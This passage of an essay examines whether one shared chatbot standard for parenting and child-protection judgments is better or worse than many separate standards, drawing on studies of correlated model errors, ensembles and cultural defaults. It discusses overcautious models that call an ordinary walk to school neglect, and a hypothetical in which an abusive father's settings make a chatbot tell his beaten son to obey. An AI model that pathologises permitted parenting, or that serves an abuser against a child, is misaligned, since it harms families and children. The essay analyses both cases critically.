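*Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) gives a general reason for the difference, which is that algorithms require far more specificity than human decision-making usually allows. Someone who builds a risk score has to choose what it predicts and which data it uses, and others can then question those choices. Mullainathan and Sunstein are among the co-authors, and Kleinberg and Raghavan also helped start the monoculture debate, so people in this field don't divide neatly into critics and defenders.

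A wrong choice of target can build discrimination into an algorithm. Sunstein (2022) warns of this in *Governing by Algorithm*, while arguing that well-built algorithms hold great promise for reducing discrimination. Kahneman's example was an attempt to predict crime in different areas from arrests, which are racially skewed. A parenting model could have the same problem if it learned what neglect is from past hotline calls. If neighbours report poor families more readily than rich ones for the same conduct, the model could learn the same bias and would then apply it everywhere.

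Hedden and Raghavan apply the detection argument to monoculture. When all firms use one ranking, anyone with access to it can trace how it leads to hiring outcomes. With several rankings, outcomes also depend on how the rankings interact. In one of their examples, two firms agree that candidate A is best, but Firm 1 ranks B second and Firm 2 ranks C second. If Firm 1 hires first, it takes A and Firm 2 takes C. If Firm 2 hires first, it takes A and Firm 1 takes B. Neither ranking alone explains why the remaining candidate is out of work. Similarly, in child protection, a family's result may depend on which of two officials saw it first, and an auditor who reads either official's reasoning may find nothing wrong.

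A researcher can easily test a chatbot by sending it the question about the eight-year-old a thousand times, changing only the mother's surname or the neighbourhood, and comparing the answers. This wouldn't work with a caseworker, who would remember the family, but human decisions can be audited in other ways. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a test for unjustified disparities that covers both. It flags decisions that favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone intended this. For child protection, such a test would need good records of many comparable cases, which an agency may have for its staff as a whole but probably not for one caseworker.

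Auditors also have to infer a model's standard from its answers, because a large language model has no line of code that defines eight as too young, and OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow its published rules. Alerts are even harder for outsiders to examine, because only the company can see which real conversations triggered one and which did not. Defenders therefore have a stronger case for a chatbot's advice, which outsiders can sample freely, than for its alerts, where mistakes could do more harm.

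### Exclusion without a quota

A model can call any number of parents neglectful, which weakens both Hedden and Raghavan's general reply on exclusion and their claims about groups.

Whether one shared algorithm is more likely than many separate ones to shut out a whole group depends on what we know about the algorithms. Critics fear a shared algorithm because many different ones are unlikely to have the same prejudice. Hedden and Raghavan consider 100 candidates and 90 firms that each hire one person. With a shared algorithm, a group ends up entirely jobless only if all its members rank in the bottom ten. With separate algorithms, they argue, this can happen even if not all 90 put the group at the bottom, because a candidate whom every firm ranks second can go unhired if each firm prefers someone different. Monoculture is certain to exclude a group if every available algorithm is extremely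 biased against some group. If none is that biased, monoculture is certain not to exclude one, but polyculture still might.

The reasoning they call mistaken is correct when people have to meet a pass mark instead of competing for a fixed number of jobs. If 90 people each judge a parent by their own standard, the parent gets no approval only if all 90 disapprove. A parent who narrowly passes each time can't lose out because someone else did better. So variety does protect a community with unusual customs, such as having ten-year-olds mind their siblings, as critics claim, provided one person's approval is enough.

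The reply on exclusion does apply where an agency has limited capacity. If a county can investigate only 500 families a month and always investigates that many, a shared model that ranks families by risk may change which families it investigates, but it can't increase the number.

The lack of a quota also helps the defenders. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. Someone might defend a mixture of strict and lenient employers as a rough lottery of this kind. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it is fair in hiring, because better-qualified candidates have stronger claims. The case for a lottery is even weaker in parenting. Two families who behave in the same way have equal claims to be left alone, and an agency can leave both alone, so scarcity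 doesn't justify letting the choice of caseworker decide between them.

Unequal resources strengthen this point. Hedden and Raghavan cite a model by Peng and Garg (2024) in which sending out more applications improves a candidate's match under polyculture but not under monoculture. They note that wealthier people can usually afford to apply more often. Parents with money can likewise pay for another psychologist's assessment or a better lawyer, while a mother who works nights may have to accept the first opinion she gets.

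### Pooling many judgments

A shared standard can draw on several points of view. One way to do this is with an ensemble, a single decision rule that combines the outputs of several others, for instance by averaging them. Hedden and Raghavan argue that an ensemble can always match a polyculture, in which separate algorithms are used, because it could simulate those algorithms and copy the result. They also argue that it can often do better.

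They tested this in simulated hiring. Each run had 1,000 candidates, whose true values came from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Firms saw only estimates of those values, with errors that had a standard deviation of 0.5. In ordinary monoculture, all firms saw the same estimate of each candidate. In polyculture, each firm had its own estimate, with an independent error. In the ensemble, all firms saw the average of the polyculture firms' estimates.

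Hedden and Raghavan ran these systems in two kinds of market. In one, firms took turns in random order, each hiring one person. In the other, each firm filled ten posts at the same time through a matching procedure that also accounted for which firms candidates preferred. They scored each system by the average true value of the people hired, scaled so that the worst possible set of hires scored 0 and the best scored 1. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the ensemble scored highest in both markets for every number of firms they tried. Polyculture was close behind, and ordinary monoculture was somewhat further back.

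The ensemble does better because it bases every hiring decision on the average of all the firms' estimates, whereas in the polyculture each firm uses only its own. With 25 firms, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.5/√25, or 0.1. The ensemble also reduces the critics' worry about learning. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring, it made clearly better choices than the polyculture and revealed about as much about which candidates were best.

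In the example of the five people who see a boy walking to school, each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly taking it for neglect. If they judge independently and a report requires a majority, the chance of a wrongful report falls to about 0.12 percent, or one in 860. If each also had a 5 percent chance of overlooking real neglect, the majority rule would reduce the risk of missing it by the same amount. This single standard, built from five opinions, is the only arrangement considered so far that protects both the wrongly suspected family and the child in danger.

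These gains depend on the firms' errors being independent. If the 25 firms' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.5 to about 0.36, and adding more firms would barely help. Hedden and Raghavan themselves consider fully independent errors implausible, for people as well as algorithms. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Bommasani and colleagues (2022) suggesting that systems built from the same pre-trained components tend to exclude the same individuals. A developer that combined five versions of its own model might therefore get nearly the same opinion from all five.

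Collecting independent opinions takes a lot of work. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that an ensemble of hiring managers would require asking every manager, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. A chatbot developer could ask less often, by having several hundred caseworkers, paediatricians and parents judge a set of sample cases and training the model on their combined answers. OpenAI's consultation with the American Psychological Association on its teen rules was much narrower. Averaging also assumes that everyone is estimating the same quantity. If a grandmother says nine and a neighbour says seven because they value safety and independence differently, eight is a compromise and may not be closer to any truth.

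Hedden and Raghavan's simulations therefore show that a well-built single standard could outperform many separate ones, but not that an ordinary chatbot does. A chatbot whose developer has settled on one view currently looks more like the ordinary monoculture, which ranked last in the simulations.

### Whether competition would correct it

Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the damage even without an ensemble. If all of a firm's rivals rely on the same ranking, the firm can gain by finding good candidates that ranking overlooks. They draw on a 2025 result by Kleinberg and others that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible total outcome is at most twice as good as the one self-interested firms reach, and the gap is usually much smaller.

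That argument works because the firm that hires badly also suffers for it. When a developer's model wrongly calls a walk to school neglect, the family is the one that suffers, through the child's lost independence or a caseworker's visit. The parents may never find out that the answer was wrong, so they have no reason to switch to a competitor. The Raine family could sue OpenAI over a death, but it is hard to imagine a successful lawsuit over a year of unnecessary lifts to school. A company that responds to the consequences it faces itself would therefore tend to make its standard too cautious. The risk that annoyed teenagers and parents will abandon the product creates some pressure against excessive warnings, but people can find correct warnings annoying too.

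*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market run by AI agents. On the first day, the agents' choices were about as uniform as theories of monoculture predict. How long the uniformity lasted depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the agents did. When too many shippers want the same carrier, it fills up or charges more, and some of them go elsewhere. Chatbot advice lacks this kind of feedback because it doesn't run out or become more expensive when many parents use it.

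Hedden and Raghavan don't claim to settle cases like this one, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work because those fields have "importantly different structures" from hiring. Child protection resembles both more than it resembles a job market, since officials judge each family against a standard and can impose measures the family doesn't want.

### One correction for every household

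The defenders' most practical argument is that a single standard is easier to correct. When people hold a mistaken standard, correcting it means changing thousands of minds. Mullainathan writes, in a column reprinted by Deccan Herald, that training against unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best. By contrast, he and his colleagues had already built a prototype that would fix the hospital software, and so had its manufacturer. A chatbot developer controls its model directly, so one correction to the rule about walking to school could reach every household that uses the product. OpenAI has already withdrawn a faulty ChatGPT update within days.

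The advantage is largest once someone has found the mistake. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a mistaken rule misjudges 1,000 families a week, whether a model or a country's officials apply it. Someone notices the officials' mistake after 20 weeks, and retraining them takes three years, during which the number of new errors falls steadily to zero. The officials misjudge 20,000 families before retraining begins and about 78,000 during it, or 98,000 in all. If the developer needs four weeks to correct its model, the model misjudges fewer families than the officials only if someone notices its mistake within 94 weeks. If discovery takes longer than that, the model misjudges more families despite the quicker repair.

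Human institutions are often slow to notice their errors too. Kahneman said in his interview that he had asked insurance executives how far two underwriters would differ on the same case. They usually guessed 10 percent, but the real figure was closer to 50. He said underwriters never learn whether they set the right premium, yet they grow more confident with experience because they keep agreeing with their own earlier decisions. A caseworker who removes a child from home likewise never sees how that child would have done at home. A single model at least gives outside researchers one system to examine, although in the hospital case the manufacturer had not intended the bias and it took outsiders to find it.

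The developer must then agree that it has made a mistake. Optum, which sold the hospital software, agreed to work with the researchers, who could show that the software passed over sicker patients. A parent who thinks nine is too old for a first walk to school has no such measurement. The developer can reply that it has chosen to be careful, and no judge will order it to reconsider. Even a willing company can fix only its own product. PBS noted that the problem was probably widespread among American health care organisations, where similar programs affect more than 200 million people. A correction by OpenAI would likewise leave the same mistake in a competitor's model.

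Fast updates also let a developer spread a new mistake as quickly as it corrects an old one. Anthropic has observed that narrow training can have broad effects, and this applies to corrections too. Loosening the rule on walking to school might also make the model more permissive about leaving a toddler alone in a bath. Retraining officials county by county is slow, but the first counties can find out that the new guidance is wrong before the last ones adopt it.

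A correction also does nothing for families whom the old standard has already harmed. Marketplace's extract from *Noise* reports that children whom heavy-handed managers had sent to foster care were more likely to have poor outcomes years later, including higher delinquency and lower earnings. Replacing those managers with a perfect algorithm wouldn't help those children. Most bad advice from a chatbot does less damage and is easier to reverse, since a mother can let her son start walking again next week. But an agency can use its files to reopen the cases of families it investigated. A developer could search its logs for parents who asked about the walk, but wouldn't know which of them had kept a child at home, or which neighbours had read the answer and called the hotline.

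## The case for several standards, and whether different models supply them

The arguments for one standard are strongest when a child is in serious danger, while those for several are strongest when parents disagree about something like bedtimes. A middle position therefore keeps a uniform minimum standard against serious abuse and lets standards vary above it. Every model, whichever company built it and whatever settings the parents had chosen, would respond the same way to a burned or starved child. Models could give different advice about the walk to school, as grandmothers and neighbours do.

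A floor suits serious abuse because a child can die if a case is missed, and because hardly any parents would defend the conduct, so a uniform rule suppresses little honest disagreement. Above the floor, a wrong standard usually does less harm, and families who do things differently provide evidence that could show it is wrong. Someone still has to decide what the floor covers. "Neglect" can mean leaving a toddler without food or letting a boy walk three streets by himself, so a developer could make the floor cover the walk just by changing how its model uses the word.

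Shi and Choo (2026), in *More Than 1v1*, propose a similar arrangement, where experts set the boundaries and families adapt the advice within them. Their proposal followed a small study with five families and three speech-language pathologists, in which a model analysed home videos of parents with children under three. The specialists wanted to remove labels such as "Poor" before parents saw the analysis, because parents might read them as verdicts on themselves. The parents found some of the softened feedback accurate but "textbook-like", and asked for advice that fitted their child's temperament and the family's routine. Shi and Choo also warn that experts who filter what parents see can become paternalistic, so they want parents to be able to see and challenge the filtering rules. The study was exploratory and did not concern abuse, so it illustrates the arrangement more than it tests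 it.

### What has to be plural

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) gives a general argument for variety. Its co-authors include Kathleen Creel, who objected with Hellman to algorithms that shut the same people out everywhere. The paper builds on Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, which are decision points people must pass to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities (pervasiveness) and if it is closer to an absolute bar than to a mild preference (strictness). Whether it is justified is a separate matter, which Fishkin calls legitimacy.

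The theory starts from an imaginary society in which only warriors have wealth and esteem, and a contest at sixteen decides who becomes one. Warriors' children win more often because they have had better food and training. Fishkin argues that giving every child the same training from birth wouldn't be enough, because one test would still decide everyone's future, and a child with a gift for writing would have nowhere to use it. Jain and colleagues conclude that a severe bottleneck needs loosening even if it is accurate and fair by its own standards.

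By this measure, a popular chatbot's advice about the walk to school is pervasive but not strict, because a mother can ignore it. A default setting on a teenager's account is stricter, and a report to a child-protection agency is stricter still. Under this theory, the most worrying standard is one that reaches many households and that few can refuse.

Variety could mean different components inside the algorithms, different criteria, different procedures, different decision-makers, or a real range of chances for different kinds of people. Jain and colleagues argue that only the range of chances is essential, and that the others matter insofar as they produce it. They imagine a rich society where a single algorithm gives 99 percent of people a good life and excludes a different 1 percent each year. The society has one decision-maker and one criterion, yet nearly everyone gets several chances.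 On their view, ten companies whose algorithms all reject the same people offer no variety worth having.

In parenting, the equivalent of an opportunity is being able to raise a child one's own way without being judged neglectful. As with the five people who see the boy on his walk, having several standards helps a parent who needs only one favourable opinion but hurts a parent whom any single critic can report. Pluralism therefore makes more sense for advice and some defaults than for reports, which fits the middle position fairly well.

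### Competing providers

The simplest design leaves variety to the market. Each developer writes its own rules and trains its own model, and parents choose among the models and can ask a second chatbot if they doubt an answer. This restores a variety of decision-makers and limits the reach of any one policy update to the customers of the company that released it. The second benefit remains even if the models otherwise have much the same faults.

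Competition between developers fails to provide several standards if everyone uses the same product, or if developers adopt each other's policies. It also lets a parent who mistreats a child shop around for the most lenient model. But the biggest doubt is whether models from different companies make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 language models, using existing answers from two public leaderboards. Helm had 71 models answering about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models answering about 12,000. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, the average was 60 percent.

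That number should be compared with how often models would match by chance. A question with k options has k − 1 wrong answers, so two models that choose among the wrong answers at random will match with probability 1/(k − 1). Helm's questions have four options, so chance is one in three, and the models matched a little less than twice that often. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and chance there is 12.7 percent. The models matched on 42 percent of them, a lower rate than on Helm but further above chance, at over three times the chance rate.

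Random guessing is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one of Helm's three wrong answers attracts 75 percent of all errors and the other two attract 12.5 percent each. When both are wrong, two models that err independently would then give the same answer about 59 percent of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as alike, although some are closer to being right. The cause of the agreement makes no difference to a mother who wants a second opinion, since she hears the same mistake twice. It matters more to someone choosing between models and human advisers, because people may also choose the tempting wrong answer.

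An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found the same tendency across whole groups of models. It examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, and with random guessing, about 23 percent of the models would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23 and 100 percent, so on about half the questions, more than 60 percent of the models gave the same wrong answer.

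The 60 percent figure from Helm doesn't apply directly to parenting. If the only possible verdicts are "neglect" and "not neglect", two models that are both wrong must agree, so the formula for agreement by chance gives 100 percent. The mother needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is, which the rate of agreement on wrong answers doesn't measure.

Kim and colleagues' other main finding, which is more worrying for competition, is that more accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Their regression for Helm implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong. If each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74 percent. Coming from the same company adds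 only about two percentage points. The models in the study are now well over a year old, and if the pattern has held, the errors of today's more accurate models are more similar still.

Models from different companies can make nearly all the same mistakes on the questions they both miss. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed the same 22 percent or so of questions on the test, and they gave the same wrong answer to almost all of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

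Exam questions have agreed answers, which parenting questions often lack. A third test came closer to a judgment call. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions across 1,800 pairings, and the researchers rated 450 of those pairings themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Errors in the human ratings may explain some of this correlation, because if a person rated a résumé too harshly, every model would look too generous.

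A simulation used the same ratings to estimate how many job applicants every firm would reject. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for an identical job. If all the firms had shared a model, 75 percent of applicants would have got no interviews. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20 percent got no interviews, some of them no doubt because they were unsuitable. Using different models thus restored a good deal of variety, though much less than independent judges would have. This is fairly encouraging for a mother who needs only one chatbot to agree with her, but chatbots, unlike the simulated firms, don't have to approve a fixed share of people.

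### The values that models share

Models could make similar mistakes about facts and still weigh a family's priorities differently. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi et al., 2026) compared the priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash using 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and advice from men and from women. The researchers had GPT-4o name the main value behind each dilemma's two options, and grouped the 2,288 values under four headings: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. The three models then had to pick one option in each dilemma without explaining why.

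For each value, Chen and colleagues calculated how often a model chose it over each of the other three, and averaged the results. All three models chose benevolence and connection least often. They chose exploration and growth more often than security, and about as often as achievement. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5 percent of the choices unchanged. All three models also gave security more weight in the women's forum than in the careers forum.

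A father who asks whether to take a better job far from his children's grandparents might therefore get a similar push from all three companies' models. Chen and colleagues call this a risk of homogenised values. But they didn't compare the models with people, so they measured the models' preference for growth against an even split, not against what parents would choose. The options that stood for connection may also have been worse ones, such as staying close to a friend who behaves badly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real option usually serves several values at once, and that a forced choice differs from ordinary advice.

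In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gave four small, inexpensive models 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum on relationships and compared their advice with the top-voted substantial human reply to each post. One of his measures, the leave ratio, uses word lists to score how far a reply favours leaving the relationship over staying. He also examined 153 posts on which at least 70 percent of the forum's substantial comments contained language about leaving.

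| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit reply | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The models clearly differ, since the highest ratio is twice the lowest, so someone who switches from one to another can get more or less caution. But on average all four are less direct than the forum, and the gap is widest where forum members agree most.

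The models differed more in how they described a problem than in what they advised. All four chose the same one of 70 categories for only 17.8 percent of posts, although some disagreement was inevitable because many categories overlapped. One post came from a woman with severe anxiety about large groups whose boyfriend insisted on spending every weekend with his family. Only GPT-4.1-nano classed this as a violation of her boundaries, yet across all posts it was one of the two models least inclined to recommend leaving. On the 891 posts where every model chose a category involving harm, their average leave ratio was still only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the forum. In Jain and colleagues' terms, variety in the criteria had not produced much variety in the outcomes.

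Van Nuenen doesn't treat the forum as correct. Its voting system rewards blunt replies, so its advice is probably more extreme than that of friends and relatives, and the models' caution could be an improvement. He also found that forum users were most certain about posts that fitted a familiar story, such as a controlling partner, which were not necessarily the most severe. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find a minimum standard by asking people what they all condemn, because they may agree most readily about the kinds of harm they have heard about most often.

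### Defaults for each country

A second design varies the standard by place. The developer works out where a user lives, looks up the norms of that country or region or trains the model on them, and has the model follow them unless the user asks for something else. A standard that was wrong for Dallas then needn't affect households in Tokyo. In October, OpenAI added a principle about social norms to its Model Spec that suggests a similar approach.

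This works only if the model has accurate information about local norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated the appropriateness of 150 scenarios, which combined 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, with 10 situations. GPT-5, and later GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated each society's average rating of each scenario.

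The models made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43 to 49 percent of the spread in the survey. Suppose parents typically allow the first walk alone at age six in one country and at ten in another. A model that shrank this four-year gap by the same proportion would put them a little under two years apart.

The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues correlated the models' estimates with the survey results across the 90 societies. The average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more openly about what they find vulgar. If so, a model might predict correctly which countries disapprove of teenage dating but not at what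 age children there go to the shop alone, because few people write about that.

Asking in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it removed between 22 and 69 percent of the shortfall in variation, but the added variation matched the real differences more closely in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a useful comparison because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) likewise found that the language of a question changes models' moral judgments without simply reproducing its speakers' values. A mother who asks in Spanish may therefore get a different verdict on the walk, but not necessarily one that Spanish-speaking parents would recognise.

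When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the models' ratings were closest to their own ratings for the United States in three cases out of four, and in the fourth the United States was second closest. The ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers. A developer that sets no local default may therefore be exporting something like a model's idea of American manners.

The survey's participants were mostly students, and it didn't ask about child-rearing, so models may do better or worse on parenting. Some evidence on broader values looks more favourable. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) finds that models represent cultural differences between countries accurately, but changes within them over time unreliably. Its questions include one from the World Values Survey on which qualities children should learn at home, such as independence, obedience and good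 manners. If that is right, a national default could hold families to the standards of an earlier generation.

The design's other weakness is that it creates one monoculture per country, which better knowledge would not fix. A family that moves from Tokyo to Dallas would get the Dallas answer, and so would every community in Dallas with its own customs. Minorities most need a second standard, and a default based on the local average is unlikely to give them one.

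### Settings chosen by parents

A third design lets each family choose its own standards. The parent answers questions, perhaps about the age for going out alone, how much privacy a teenager gets and how strict the household is. The product saves the answers and adds them to the model's instructions in every conversation. The developer's fixed rules still apply, and the model follows the family's choices wherever those rules allow.

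Such settings are easy to write. *Simulating Family Conversations using LLMs* (2024) used one paragraph of instructions to make a model speak as an authoritarian parent, who demands obedience without discussion, and another to make it speak as an authoritative parent, who sets clear limits but explains them warmly. A developer could adapt these paragraphs to shape the advice a parent receives. In principle, this design restores more variety than any other, because even two families on the same street can have different standards, but households that never open the settings page will still share the developer's default.

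A setting may also change how a model talks more than the standard it applies. In an additional test on 500 posts, van Nuenen told the models to reply as a member of the Reddit forum would. This closed 48 percent of the gap in hedging and 38 percent of the gap in recommending that people leave. But the gap in giving people explicit permission to act, as opposed to sympathy, grew by 77 percent. DeepSeek took on the forum's voice convincingly, while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. A parent who selects "relaxed about independence" might similarly get a more casual tone but the same warning about the walk.

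The most serious failure occurs when a parent uses the settings to hide harm. A father who beats his fourteen-year-old son with a belt could set the boy's account to strict discipline, instruct the model to support parental authority and treat complaints about punishment as a private family matter, and turn off the alerts. If the boy asked whether other fathers do this, a model that followed the settings would tell him to respect his father's rules. Leaving the alerts on would not help much, because OpenAI sends them to the linked parent, here the father.

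A floor has to include some answers that parents cannot change. Whatever the settings, the model should tell the boy that nobody may beat him and where he can get help, and should not tell his father that he asked. Settings that are harmless individually but can be harmful together are harder to guard against. Many good parents are strict, limit their children's privacy or prefer to keep family problems within the family, but a child whose account combines all three may have no one to go to for help. Shi and Choo warn of a related problem, in which advice gradually departs from professional standards as it adapts more closely to a family's preferences.

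Developers could test for such combinations before offering them. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark for how safely models talk to children, has one model play a child who keeps asking follow-up questions. In one scenario, the child admits to sometimes wanting to hurt themselves, and in another the child asks about taking medicine alone. Running conversations like these under each combination of parental settings would show which combinations weaken the floor. But a floor that reacts to every mention of punishment would again hold ordinary strict households to the developer's own standard.

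### Ensembles and deliberate randomness

The last design keeps one service but builds variety into it. One version, an ensemble, sends the mother's question to several models and returns the majority view. Every household still gets the same answer, so this doesn't produce the variety of outcomes that Jain and colleagues consider essential. It can reduce mistakes, but only if the models' errors are different enough.

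Different models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the others often outvoted it. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations, firms that used the latest and most accurate models likewise hired better people than firms that used a more varied set.

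The service could show the mother the disagreement instead of settling it. If five models approve the walk and two answer that eight is too young, telling her so gives her a real choice and suggests that the question is open. But because the models make such similar errors, agreement among all seven should reassure her much less than agreement among seven parents who decided separately.

Randomness can produce varied outcomes even with a single model. Jain and colleagues recommend it where different algorithms still produce the same results, or where there is only one algorithm. They would use it only when the predictions are too uncertain to separate the candidates, so that the decision-maker loses nothing. In parenting, a developer would identify questions on which the evidence supports more than one answer, such as two ways of settling a toddler. It would then assign each household one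 answer at random and keep to it, so that a mother doesn't get the opposite advice the next night. Both methods would stay in use, and people could keep learning which works better.

The random choice has to be between standards, because making a model's wording more random isn't enough. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and others (2024), who found that adjusting a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, still left its answers too similar. Van Nuenen also found that lowering the temperature did little to change the models' advice.

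Deliberate randomness also depends on the developer recognising that a question is open. A developer that is confidently wrong about the walk to school will see no reason to randomise. Randomness also means treating similar cases differently. Most parents could probably accept this for bedtime advice if the company was open about it. But it would be indefensible for an alert about a suicidal teenager or a report that could lead to a caseworker's visit, so a shared minimum standard would again have to govern those decisions.

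### The missing study of parenting advice

None of the studies above measures whether different models give parents different standards. Searches of preprint and medical databases found no study that compared answers to the same questions about discipline or supervision across models, across languages, or before and after an update, although one may exist elsewhere.

The closest studies concern health. *Comparison of different artificial intelligence tools' answers to questions* compared how ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini 1.5 answered ten questions about early intervention from families with at-risk infants. The answers were similar in quality, with statistically significant differences on two questions. Equally good answers can still recommend different things, so this is little evidence of whether the models share a standard. *LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers* gave three models identical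 questions in a parent's words, each in a new conversation, but recorded only one answer per question. That isn't enough to distinguish a lasting difference between models from ordinary variation in one model's replies.

*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* has a design closer to what is needed. It gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet the same short case descriptions: 78 about substance misuse, 52 about suicide or self-harm and 50 about domestic violence. For each case, the models had to say whether there was a risk, rate its severity from none to high and identify anything that protected the person. Replacing these cases with scenes from family life would make a usable test of parenting standards.

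*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to choose, from the World Values Survey list, up to five qualities for children to learn at home. People around the world have answered the same question, so researchers can compare their answers directly with the models'. But a model that chooses independence over obedience might still call the walk to school neglect, so researchers would also need concrete cases.

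A study that could settle the matter would start with a few dozen such cases, including the eight-year-old's walk, a ten-year-old minding younger siblings, a father reading his fifteen-year-old's messages, a smack, and some instances of plain abuse. Researchers would put each case to models from several companies many times, in a new conversation each time, and ask for a rating from 0 (no concern) to 10 (a child needs protecting now). Parents from different communities, caseworkers and paediatricians would rate the same cases. A scale works better than a yes-or-no question because it shows how much two raters disagree.

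The main comparison is between the spread of the models' average ratings and the spread of parents' and practitioners' ratings. Suppose parents' ratings of the walk had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the models' averages had a standard deviation of 0.5. A mother who switched chatbots would then find about a fifth of the variety she could find by asking other parents. If the two figures were close, competition would already supply much of the variety that critics fear losing. For the cases of plain abuse, the middle position requires the models' ratings to be high and close together, and a wide spread would mean that no common floor exists.

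The researchers would repeat the exercise after each major update. If one company's ratings of the walk jumped and the others' stayed the same, families could still get a different standard from another company's model. If several companies' ratings rose within a few months of each other, with no change in what parents and practitioners thought, the models would be behaving like a monoculture even though different companies made them. The first round has to take place before the updates, because companies retire old models and researchers can't test them afterwards.

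## What counts as a mistake in a parenting standard

Comparing models' ratings with parents' ratings would show how far the two differ, but not which is right. Any figure for how often a model misjudges families has the same problem. Anyone can check a forecaster's 30 percent chances of rain by counting how often it rained on those days. But when a chatbot tells a mother that her eight-year-old son's walk to school is neglect, later events don't by themselves show whether the verdict was wrong. If the boy arrives safely every day for a year, someone can still argue that the risk was too high. If a car hits him, the walk may still have been a reasonable risk.

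### Three parts of one rule

Mistakes in a parenting standard are easier to identify once the standard is split into a factual claim, a threshold and a value. In a standard for when children may walk alone, the factual claim is how often children of a given age are seriously harmed when they do. The threshold is how much of that risk is acceptable. The value is how much a child's independence matters compared with the safety of supervision.

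Good evidence on the factual claim is hard to get. The relevant number is how much riskier walking is than going by car, since a boy who doesn't walk is usually driven. Injury rates among children who already walk alone may mislead, because their parents have probably picked quiet roads and waited until the child seemed sensible. The value also depends partly on facts, since much of the case for independence is that it makes children more capable.

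An inequality connects the three parts. Let q be the extra chance of a serious injury from a school year of walking, L the badness of that injury, and B the good that the year of walking does the child, in the same units as L. The walk is worthwhile if B > qL, or equivalently if q < B/L. The threshold B/L depends on how someone weighs a more confident child against an injured one.

In a hypothetical example, one mother thinks a serious injury is 10,000 times as bad as a year of walking is good, and another thinks it is 100,000 times as bad.

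| Extra risk over a year | First mother (limit 1 in 10,000) | Second mother (limit 1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | Drives her son | Drives her son |
| 1 in 30,000 | Lets him walk | Drives her son |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Lets him walk | Lets him walk |

If the true risk is 1 in 30,000, the mothers disagree even though neither is wrong about the facts. A chatbot that puts the risk at 1 in 2,000 misleads the first mother, and accident figures could reveal the mistake. But if it gives the correct figure and calls the risk too high, it is applying the second mother's limit, and accident figures can't refute that judgment. Data can settle the disagreement only if the risk turns out to be above both mothers' limits or below both.

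Calling a parent neglectful needs a separate and much higher threshold than calling a decision unwise. The second mother can think the walk is unwise without thinking that a caseworker should visit the first. The invented update replaced questions about traffic with a verdict of neglect. It could have switched the model from one threshold to the other without changing the model's estimate of the risk.

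### Mnookin on the best interests of the child

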